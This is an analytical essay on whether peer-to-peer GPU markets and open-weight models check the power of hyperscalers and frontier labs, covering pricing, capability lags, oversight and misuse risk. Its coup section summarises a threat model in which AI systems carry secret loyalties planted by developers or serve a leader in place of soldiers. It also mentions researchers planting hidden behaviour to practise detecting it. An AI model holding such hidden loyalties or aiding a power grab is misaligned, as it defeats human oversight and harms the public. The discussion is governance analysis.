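Large hosts also have lower costs, especially for electricity. If the rent for an RTX 3090 fell from December's $0.17 an hour to $0.12, the host's share would be just under 10 cents. A household paying $0.30 per kilowatt-hour would spend 10.5 cents an hour on electricity, so it would lose money and switch off its card. An industrial host paying $0.08 per kilowatt-hour would keep operating because it would still earn nearly 7 cents an hour after electricity.

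Like cheap electricity, checking for cheats favours large hosts. In Lin and Zhang's scheme, each host needs about 0.32 rechecks a day, no matter how many jobs it does. A hundred people with one card each would therefore need 32 a day between them, while one host with the same hundred cards would need 0.32. The saving is small, since even a host with 200 jobs a day needs rechecks on just 0.16% of them.

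### One market without an owner

Advocates can accept all this and still argue that everyone can trade in one market without a single company owning it. *Monopoly without a Monopolist* (Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi, 2021) makes this argument about Bitcoin. Everyone who pays in bitcoin has to use the same system, but fixed rules govern it and anyone can become a miner. Users bid against each other for faster transactions, and no operator can raise fees just because users have nowhere else to go. The drawback is delay, because users pay those fees only when the system is congested enough to make them wait.

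A GPU market could work like this only if no small group could rewrite its rules. Bittensor doesn't meet that condition as long as two keys are enough to change its software. Akash comes closer because its token holders vote, but it is hard to say how much closer without figures on who holds the votes.

Judging the work is a harder problem. Bitcoin largely avoids it because anyone can check a miner's result with a single quick calculation, without a trusted judge. An AI model's answer can't be checked that easily, so most users will leave the checking to someone else. Lin and Zhang's plan limits how far that party can abuse the role. A random number published after a job is recorded determines whether the job is rechecked. Anyone can repeat the calculation that selects jobs, so an operator can't secretly exempt its friends from rechecks. Independent auditors would do the rechecks and sign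 their verdicts, and hosts could appeal.

Hosts and renters also have to be able to leave an operator without leaving the market. In the last stage of the plan, several operators would accept the same offers, receipts, verdicts and penalties. A host that switched operators would keep its record and its access to customers. If the card stayed rented 60% of the time with any operator, an operator that took a 50% cut would lose its hosts to one that took 10%, and the biggest operator would lose the advantage of its size. Lin and Zhang have published the design for that stage, but BeeNet has reached only the first.

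## Whether widely held modest compute limits the largest holders

A peer-to-peer market would leave the hyperscalers and frontier labs with all the compute they have now, even if nobody controlled it. The advocates' sixth premise is that such a market would limit what these companies can do with their compute. The counterweight claim requires this premise, and whether the premise is true depends on which kind of power is meant.

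Power over terms is a company's ability to raise prices, impose conditions and turn customers away. Power over capabilities is control over what the most capable models can do and who may use them. Political power is influence over a country's governing institutions, up to the ability to take them over.

Some uses of compute require a fixed amount, while others depend on how much each side has relative to its rival. A hospital that wants to summarize its records needs enough GPUs for that job, however many Google has. But if an attacker and a defender are searching the same software for flaws, doubling both sides' compute helps neither. Peer-to-peer markets can give people enough compute for a fixed job, but the hyperscalers' share of all compute has still been rising.

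### A way out through open models

A customer who dislikes OpenAI's prices or rules can download an open-weight model and run it on rented GPUs. The customer will stay with the closed model only as long as

closed price − open price ≤ the closed model's extra value to that customer.

If an open model costs a translation firm $1 per million tokens, and a closed model is worth $2 more to the firm, the closed model's provider can charge up to $3. This cap is close to the open model's price for routine work, where the models are about equally good, and well above it for the hardest work.

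By 2026 the cap was tight for a lot of work. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion.

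The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 also fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly three each year, according to Mozilla. Open models weren't the only cause, because the closed labs were also undercutting one another. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products cut prices until they barely cover the cost of each extra sale.

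Open weights also limit what a provider can forbid, because a company that closes a customer's account can't take back weights the customer has already downloaded. When DeepSeek raised its output token prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level on 16 August, customers who were using a model with published weights could pay another company to run the same model, an option OpenAI's customers don't have.

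Many developers already use open models instead of closed ones, or keep them as an option. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. 27% of developers named infrastructure or compute costs as an obstacle, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Cheap GPUs would help with the costs. Another 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and running the model on a stranger's PC would make those problems worse.

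### How much of this needs small owners

Most people who run open models don't need a peer-to-peer market, because ordinary clouds and neoclouds host the models too. The best open models are also too big for most peer-to-peer hosts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which would fill 18 H100s or 59 gaming cards. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for one GPU scored 23 points below. Scattered gaming cards are therefore an alternative mainly for people with simpler work.

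An alternative also has to have room for the customers who leave. William Landes and Richard Posner published a formula for this in 1981. Let *s* be a dominant seller's share of the market, *D* the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and *R* the percentage by which rivals increase their supply. The most profitable margin for the dominant seller, as a fraction of the price, is

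margin = *s* ÷ [*D* + (1 − *s*) × *R*].

A holder with half the market has a margin of 25% when *D* = 1 and *R* = 2. If a chip shortage prevents rivals from adding supply, *R* falls to zero and the margin doubles to 50%. If instead a peer-to-peer market has 1% of total supply and its hosts respond unusually fast, with *R* = 5, while the other rivals stay at 2, the margin falls from 25% to 24.6%.

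The formula assumes a single dominant seller, whereas the hyperscalers also compete with each other. But it suggests a condition missing from the Libermans' argument that an open network makes the hyperscalers optional: the network would have to be large, or able to grow quickly, before most customers could treat it as an alternative.

### Three months behind, or ten

The largest holders' power over capabilities depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

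The lag is longer in some of the areas that matter most for power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that in October it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

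All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead is three months longer than the published lag.

A steady lag can also hide a growing gap. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks

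2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If progress sped up until the length doubled every two months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

The lag may not matter to someone whose task stays the same, since a model that could do the task in April can still do it in August. Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can't fully retrace how the developers made these models. What outsiders learn from an open model also may not apply to a stronger one that only its developer can inspect.

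### Who supplies the open models

The best open-weight models mostly come from companies that are large themselves or have large backers. Amazon, which made Ergo, is a hyperscaler. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had Alibaba and Tencent among its investors in 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. Using these models to avoid one group of big companies therefore usually means relying on another.

These companies have had business reasons for giving models away, and those reasons can change. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta released its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and because it had started late, with a model too weak to sell against the leaders. The Llama licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Korinek and Vipra think Meta wrote that rule to keep rival social networks from benefiting.

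If companies stopped releasing weights, people would keep the open models they had, but those models would fall behind closed ones. By Mozilla's figures, closed models would go from handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can handle to almost eight times as long within a year. Providers of closed models could then charge more and forbid more uses, at least for demanding work.

Decentralized training might fill part of this gap, but it would have to produce much larger models, since Kimi K3 has 39 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, which was trained this way. Epoch AI's hope that it will yield larger open models also depends on the networks continuing to publish their weights.

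Publishing the weights makes it harder to pay the people who trained the model. Once anyone can download it, a company that contributed nothing to the training can sell access for little more than the cost of running it. This is a problem for Brukhman's idea that contributors' earnings could replace a rich company willing to lose money. A network can keep the weights private and charge for access, but outsiders then lose much of the benefit. It can also pay contributors in newly created tokens, as Bittensor does, though the money then comes from people willing to buy the tokens.

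### When being ahead is what counts

Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why the leaders might pull away. The first is that training is a large fixed expense, while serving one more customer is cheap, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. If each competitor needs $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier and the market yields $60 billion a year to cover it, there is room for six competitors. If the expense triples and the market only doubles, there is room for four. If the expense keeps growing faster than the market, this leads to a natural monopoly, a market that can support only one company.

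It hadn't happened by late 2026, partly because the market was growing so fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power, a rough guide to what rivals must match, grew about fourfold. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated, but by November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. Some of the successful newcomers were very rich, though. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which in Korinek and Vipra's view shows that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Practically no one on a peer-to-peer market could spend that much.

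The other reason is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better AI uses it to build the next model sooner. They add a condition, that further progress mustn't become difficult too quickly. A simple growth model shows how much hangs on it. Let *A* be the quality of a lab's AI, and suppose it improves at the rate

*k* × *A*^φ.

Here *k* rises with the compute the lab spends on research. The exponent φ combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

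| Value of φ | Two labs with equal compute | The leader has more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The head start fades | The leader's advantage settles at a fixed ratio |
| Exactly 1 | The ratio between them stays the same | The ratio keeps growing |
| Above 1 | Even a small head start keeps growing | The same, but sooner |

With φ = 0.5 and a leader whose *k* is four times the follower's, the leader's AI ends up 16 times as good by this measure. In every row, the leader's advantage depends on its compute relative to the follower's, so doubling everybody's *k* makes them all progress faster without helping the follower catch up.

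The model leaves out copying, which has been important so far. Followers read published research, hire the leaders' staff and learn from their products. The best open models remain only months behind, which suggests that copying has roughly kept pace with the loop. But this evidence comes largely from a period when people did most of the research. In late 2024 AI wrote just over a quarter of Google's new code, according to Korinek and Vipra. A loop that was weak then could become much stronger as AI takes over more of the work. If it does, millions of people with eight GPUs each won't hold the leaders back, because none of them can run a competing research programme alone.

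### Taking over a government

Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has stopped many attempts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests before the armed forces use them. A few insiders could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

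Widely held modest compute doesn't prevent a leader from replacing soldiers and officials with AI. If a president has enough capable AI to run a ministry without its staff, other people's GPUs don't restore the staff's power to refuse orders. The president needs a certain amount of compute to do this, and would still have it if everyone else had more.

Modest compute helps a little against secret loyalties, because researchers can use it to plant hidden behaviour in open-weight models and practise finding it. But they or an official auditor still need permission to examine the closed model that an army is about to install.

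Open models could help most against exclusive access, because they shorten the time during which only a few people have a dangerous ability. A six-month lead in cyber capabilities could still be long enough to do great damage. Even if everyone had the same model, a company with 100 times the compute could run about 100 times as many copies of it, all looking for weaknesses at once.

The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* has premises that may fail. AI would have to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, the armed forces would have to let it, and the people who noticed the plot would have to keep quiet or lack the means to stop it. The argument is most plausible for a head of state who already commands an army, and least plausible for a company that would have to acquire one. Still, the paper's remedies all concern the most capable systems, which shows how little modest compute bears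 on the problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

### Doubling the small while the largest quadruples

A hypothetical case can illustrate all three kinds of power. Suppose the largest holder has a million H100s, and 125,000 small groups have eight each, also a million in total. Then every small group doubles its compute while the largest holder quadruples its own.

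| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in each small group | 8 | 16 |
| H100s in all small groups together | 1 million | 2 million |
| H100s of the largest holder | 1 million | 4 million |
| Small groups' share of the total | 50% | 33% |
| Largest holder's margin, by Landes and Posner's formula | 25% | 40% |
| Largest holder's chance of winning a contest, if the odds follow compute | 50% | 67% |
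| The same, if the odds follow the square of compute | 50% | 80% |

Each small group can now run a model twice as large or handle twice as many requests. A group whose needs haven't changed may no longer have to buy anything from the largest holder. For groups that must still buy, the largest holder's margin is bigger under the formula (with *D* = 1 and *R* = 2, as before), but they may pay less because total supply has tripled. The largest holder therefore has less power to set terms for groups with fixed needs, and may have more power over everyone else.

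Power over capabilities shifts towards the largest holder. A small group can fine-tune a model in half the time it took before, but the gap between its largest possible training run and the leader's has doubled. Korinek and Vipra cite 4.1-fold annual growth in frontier training compute. At that rate, frontier compute doubles in about six months, so the small group has fallen behind by another half-year of frontier growth.

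The small groups do even worse in a political contest, because the odds in the table are calculated as if all 125,000 acted as one, which would be very hard. The largest holder may also cross a threshold. If replacing a government's staff took three million H100s, the largest holder could do so only once it had that many, however the rest of the compute is distributed.

The outcome would be different if the small groups grew faster than the largest holder. Peer-to-peer markets could help by making it worthwhile to buy more GPUs. But putting an already idle card to use is a one-time gain, while the largest holders buy new chips every year.

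### Institutions that can say no

Small holders would also have to organize. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues that decentralization needs institutions to work. Chalmers is mainly criticizing groups, such as the AI Now Institute, that want to move authority over AI to the communities it affects. A community-owned network needs somebody to pay for machines, set technical standards, settle disputes and protect it from richer rivals, and Chalmers doubts that voluntary agreement can provide all this. Chalmers also cites Marx's objection to the anarchist Proudhon, that changing who owns production doesn't decentralize it if the process has to be centralized.

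Peer-to-peer markets address part of this. Renters' payments pay for the machines, and the software sets the standards. Settling disputes is harder, as the quarrel between Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder showed.

Chalmers's own model comes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules, lived with the results and noticed violations as they worked, and several overlapping bodies enforced the rules. In Valencia, local associations of farmers divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles their disputes. For AI, Chalmers suggests that medical licensing bodies could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, insurers could charge more for careless use, and public purchasers could reject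 systems that fall short of professional standards. One reader objected that professionals may call a tool unsafe because it threatens their jobs.

Cosmos Institute's essay concedes that none of this can undo the concentration of frontier AI production in a few labs. But such institutions could make modest compute a more useful check, because they have the authority to act on the alternatives and evidence it provides. A hospital's refusal to buy a lab's model puts more pressure on the lab if an open-weight model on rented GPUs can do the same job, and a licensing body can make better decisions if independent researchers have the GPUs to test the tools.

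Competition law more directly addresses the power to set terms. Korinek and Vipra discuss closer scrutiny of acquisitions and exclusive cloud deals, common technical standards that make switching easier, and rules against favouring some customers over others. But the law may be too slow. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires a company to meet its criteria for three years before it counts as a "gatekeeper" with special duties. Frontier training compute, growing 4.1-fold a year, increases almost 70-fold in that time.

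Public compute can provide open models that don't depend on a company's business strategy. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Training such a model takes a large cluster, so public compute moves some of the concentration from companies to governments, though voters can remove a government.

Of these checks, only oversight of the largest developers applies to the most capable models before anyone uses them, so it is the most direct check on power over capabilities and on political power. It is also easier while frontier training takes place in a few huge data centres that governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI points out that decentralized training limits what such regulation can cover. If scattered owners trained frontier models, as Brukhman hopes, they would weaken both the labs' control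 over AI and governments' ability to oversee it.

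## Whether wider access to compute raises the risk of misuse

A market that rents cheap GPUs to students will rent them to criminals too. The advocates' seventh premise is that the added risk of misuse does not outweigh the gain. Added risk is the difference that the market makes:

added risk = risk with the market − risk without it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a serious crime with AI. Ordinary clouds and home computers already give 980 of them enough compute, and a peer-to-peer market would give it to another 10. If one in a hundred of those with enough compute succeeds, the market raises the expected number of crimes from 9.8 to 9.9, a small addition to a risk that was already high.

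Most warnings concern the total risk of AI misuse. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, for instance, reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. That is a reason to worry about capable models, but it isn't an estimate of how much risk another way of renting GPUs would add.

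### What an attacker would need

| Ingredient | Where it comes from already | What a peer-to-peer market adds |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Open weights, or paid access to a closed model | Nothing |
| Compute to run or adapt it | Ordinary clouds, companies that host open models, home GPUs | More sellers, sometimes lower prices |
| Skill | Training and experience, and increasingly the model itself | Nothing directly |
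| Materials, or a way to reach the target | Depends on the crime | Nothing |

A recent experiment gives an idea of how much the second row matters. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, build attacks on a widely used program in a test environment. Each successful attack took about $1,000 of compute. The researchers had spent over $100,000 to get to that point, including the test environment and early trials. They spent about the same amount on a second program without producing a successful attack. They used ordinary providers, none of which intervened.

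At half the price, each attack would have cost $500. The saving might matter to attackers with very little money, but it wouldn't have given them the researchers' skill. The model also doesn't need unusual hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at half a byte each. Seven gaming cards in one machine could hold that, and so could a small server from any neocloud.

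Today's peer-to-peer markets seem to add little risk of misuse, mainly because renters can already get the same compute elsewhere. The added risk would grow if ordinary clouds began checking renters' identities and peer-to-peer markets didn't, though Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

### Cheaper for everyone, but first for a few

Dangerous capabilities would get cheaper even without a new market. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falling costs to chips that perform more operations per dollar and methods that need fewer operations to reach the same result. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell almost fourfold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

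Falling costs have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described earlier for training data. A given capability costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more capability each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first (the performance effect).

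Take a capability that costs $100 million to train today, and suppose the cost falls threefold a year. Somebody with $100,000 can afford it after

ln(100,000,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years,

or early in 2033.

| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million capability | What $100,000 buys, at today's costs | What $100 million buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100,000 | $100 million |
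| 2.1 | $10 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 4.2 | $1 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 6.3 | $100,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |

The small budget reaches the level the large one had reached earlier, but the large one is still a thousand times ahead. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that the leaders' spending on training compute doubles every two years, which would widen the gap to about 8,800-fold by 2033.

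Epoch AI estimates that better software alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, which would move the date from 2033 to late 2030. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but training costs may fall at a different rate.

A peer-to-peer market that halved the price of compute would bring the date forward once, by about seven and a half months (ln 2 ÷ ln 3 years). Even this assumes that the training could run on scattered machines.

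### Downloading instead of training

The six-year wait is misleading because most people who want a capable model will never train one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without paying to train it. The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by three or four months on general tests and perhaps six or seven on cyber tasks (see the previous section). Britain's AI Security Institute measured a cyber lag of up to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag. This open-weight model, released in June, roughly matched the cyber abilities of a closed model from February and the general abilities of one from December 2025.

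These models usually need a server, but smaller ones soon reach similar scores. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the scores of the best open models that fit in the card's memory, up to about 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, with those of the best models of any size over time. The average lag was 6.3 months on one broad index, 7.4 on a test of difficult science questions and 12.4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. The true lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests, and because Epoch's memory calculation assumed short texts, while models that reason at length need more memory.

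Epoch AI's 2026 update covers open models of every size and gives no new figure for gaming cards. Other evidence suggests that the models small machines can run have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the best open model that would run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on one index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Such a laptop has four times the memory of an RTX 5090, so this result doesn't directly update the figure for gaming cards.

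If large open models arrive after about four months and versions that run on a gaming card arrive after 6 to 12 months, then for two to eight months somebody without a server has to rent one or pay for hosted access. A peer-to-peer market adds most during that period. Afterwards it mainly helps people who can't afford a card, or who want to run many copies at once.

### Why oversight looks for large clusters

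Many proposals for regulating advanced AI start with compute because it is easier to see than software or ideas. A training cluster that draws over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, is much easier for a government to notice than what a programmer is working on. Officials could require the cluster's owner to report large training runs, test the resulting models for dangerous abilities and, in an emergency, switch them off.

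Regulators can limit misuse by overseeing large computing sites only if three assumptions hold. The most dangerous abilities must appear first in the models trained with the most compute, those models must need large, visible sites, and few enough companies must own such sites for a regulator to watch them all. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The access effect gradually weakens the first assumption, since later models can reach the same ability with less compute. Some specialized biology tools never fit that assumption, because they need a tiny fraction of the compute of a large language model.

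Rules based on a fixed amount of compute age for the same reason. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a run of Covenant's size could match what 10²⁵ FLOP buys today after

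ln 21 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.7 years,

even if decentralized runs didn't grow at all. Matching what 10²⁶ FLOP buys today would take about three years. Both figures assume that small projects learn the best methods as quickly as the labs do, and the labs increasingly keep those methods secret.

Researchers disagree about how soon decentralized training will become a problem for oversight. Kryś and colleagues argued in 2025 that it could make oversight much harder, but they expected the hyperscalers to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They took no position on whether decentralization is good overall, and thought governments might not need to intervene if decentralized training stayed well behind the frontier and defences improved. Epoch AI also saw a limit on oversight but doubted that decentralized runs would catch up with the frontier this decade.

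In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, also from 2025, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the researchers behind the access and performance effects, said the fears were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together, so a government would have few companies to watch. Their argument mostly concerns large companies that spread training over several data centres. It applies to thousands of small owners only while those owners can't gather enough hardware.

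A model trained in a decentralized run adds to the risk of misuse only if it is more capable than the best models already available to download, and so far none has been. The model that Transformer's article gave as an example of low-communication training had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which came later, was seven times as large but only roughly matched a model from 2023, so anyone looking for a model to misuse could already download a better one.

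Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, might raise the risk. But INTELLECT-2, which was trained this way on scattered machines, started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that others had already trained. According to Kryś and colleagues, later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse than QwQ-32B, for reasons that may have nothing to do with decentralization. They also point out that decentralized training would add more risk if the companies that now publish their weights stopped, because it might then become the main source of new open models.

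Running a model is harder to oversee than training one. But Kryś and colleagues note that publishing weights doesn't let everyone use a model on a large scale, because running thousands of copies still takes hardware that mostly sits in data centres. Authorities can ask the owners of that hardware to stop serving a dangerous user. Vast.ai could also cut off such a user, since one company manages its market, but a network that truly had no operator might not be able to. The advocates' fifth and seventh premises are therefore in tension, because spreading control of a market more widely leaves fewer people able to stop its misuse.

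### When defenders gain too

Cheap compute also helps people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Whether they gain more than attackers depends on what each side does with it, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. An attacker finds each with probability *a*, and defenders leave each unfixed with probability *u*. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that still works is

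1 − (1 − *a* × *u*)²⁰.

| | Attacker finds each flaw | Defenders leave each unfixed | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Attacker finds twice as many, defenders leave half as many | 20% | 25% | 64% |
| Defenders improve only a little | 20% | 40% | 81% |
| Defenders improve a lot | 20% | 10% | 33% |

Wider access to compute can make software safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how quickly defenders turn a newly found vulnerability into a fix that reaches users. Much of that work needs people rather than GPUs. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance of benefit and harm, but they urge software makers to deliver security fixes faster.

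Defenders also benefit from getting a new capability first. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, followed about five months later. Its maker held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A long head start helps much less if defenders fix flaws slowly. If they fix half the remaining flaws each month, 3% are left after five months and 71% after two weeks. If they fix only a tenth each month, 59% are left after five months and 95% after two weeks.

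Giving selected defenders a head start leaves out everyone else. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that most defenders couldn't use the best closed model just as open weights were giving attackers nearly the same abilities. Saxe expects criminals to set up their own services for running open models, as they already do for malware. If so, attackers may have little need for a public GPU market. A small company that wants to test its own software might benefit more from such a market, although it would be unwise to put unreleased code and a list of unfixed flaws on a stranger's machine.

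The argument remains unsettled after GLM-5.3's first months of availability. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written that even an early leak of Mythos would have sped up existing risks rather than created a new kind. After many serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely kept to that view but admitted being nervous about it. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and Lambert took the rush to repair software as a sign that defences were working. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, stress the gain to attackers but accept that defenders gain too.

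A head start in AI may offer much less protection in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a harmful agent designed with a weaker model. But an attacker also needs physical materials, which GPU markets do not sell. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would still work after the necessary knowledge became widely available.

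### Misuse by the few

Restricting compute to a few companies would make them easier to monitor, but it would also make everyone else more dependent on their good behaviour. Because of the performance effect, the largest developers usually have a dangerous ability first, whether or not small owners can rent out their GPUs. Their leaders might abuse it, as in the scenarios for seizing a government, or a foreign state or criminal group might steal the model. The developers may also not know that a model has a dangerous ability, since some abilities are discovered only after release.

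Independent researchers with rented GPUs can find some dangerous abilities in open-weight models. Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to test their models for such abilities, and governments to require those developers to share what they learn. They also suggest paying these developers to build defences, because a company with the most compute can run the most copies of a defensive model even after attackers have an equally good one.
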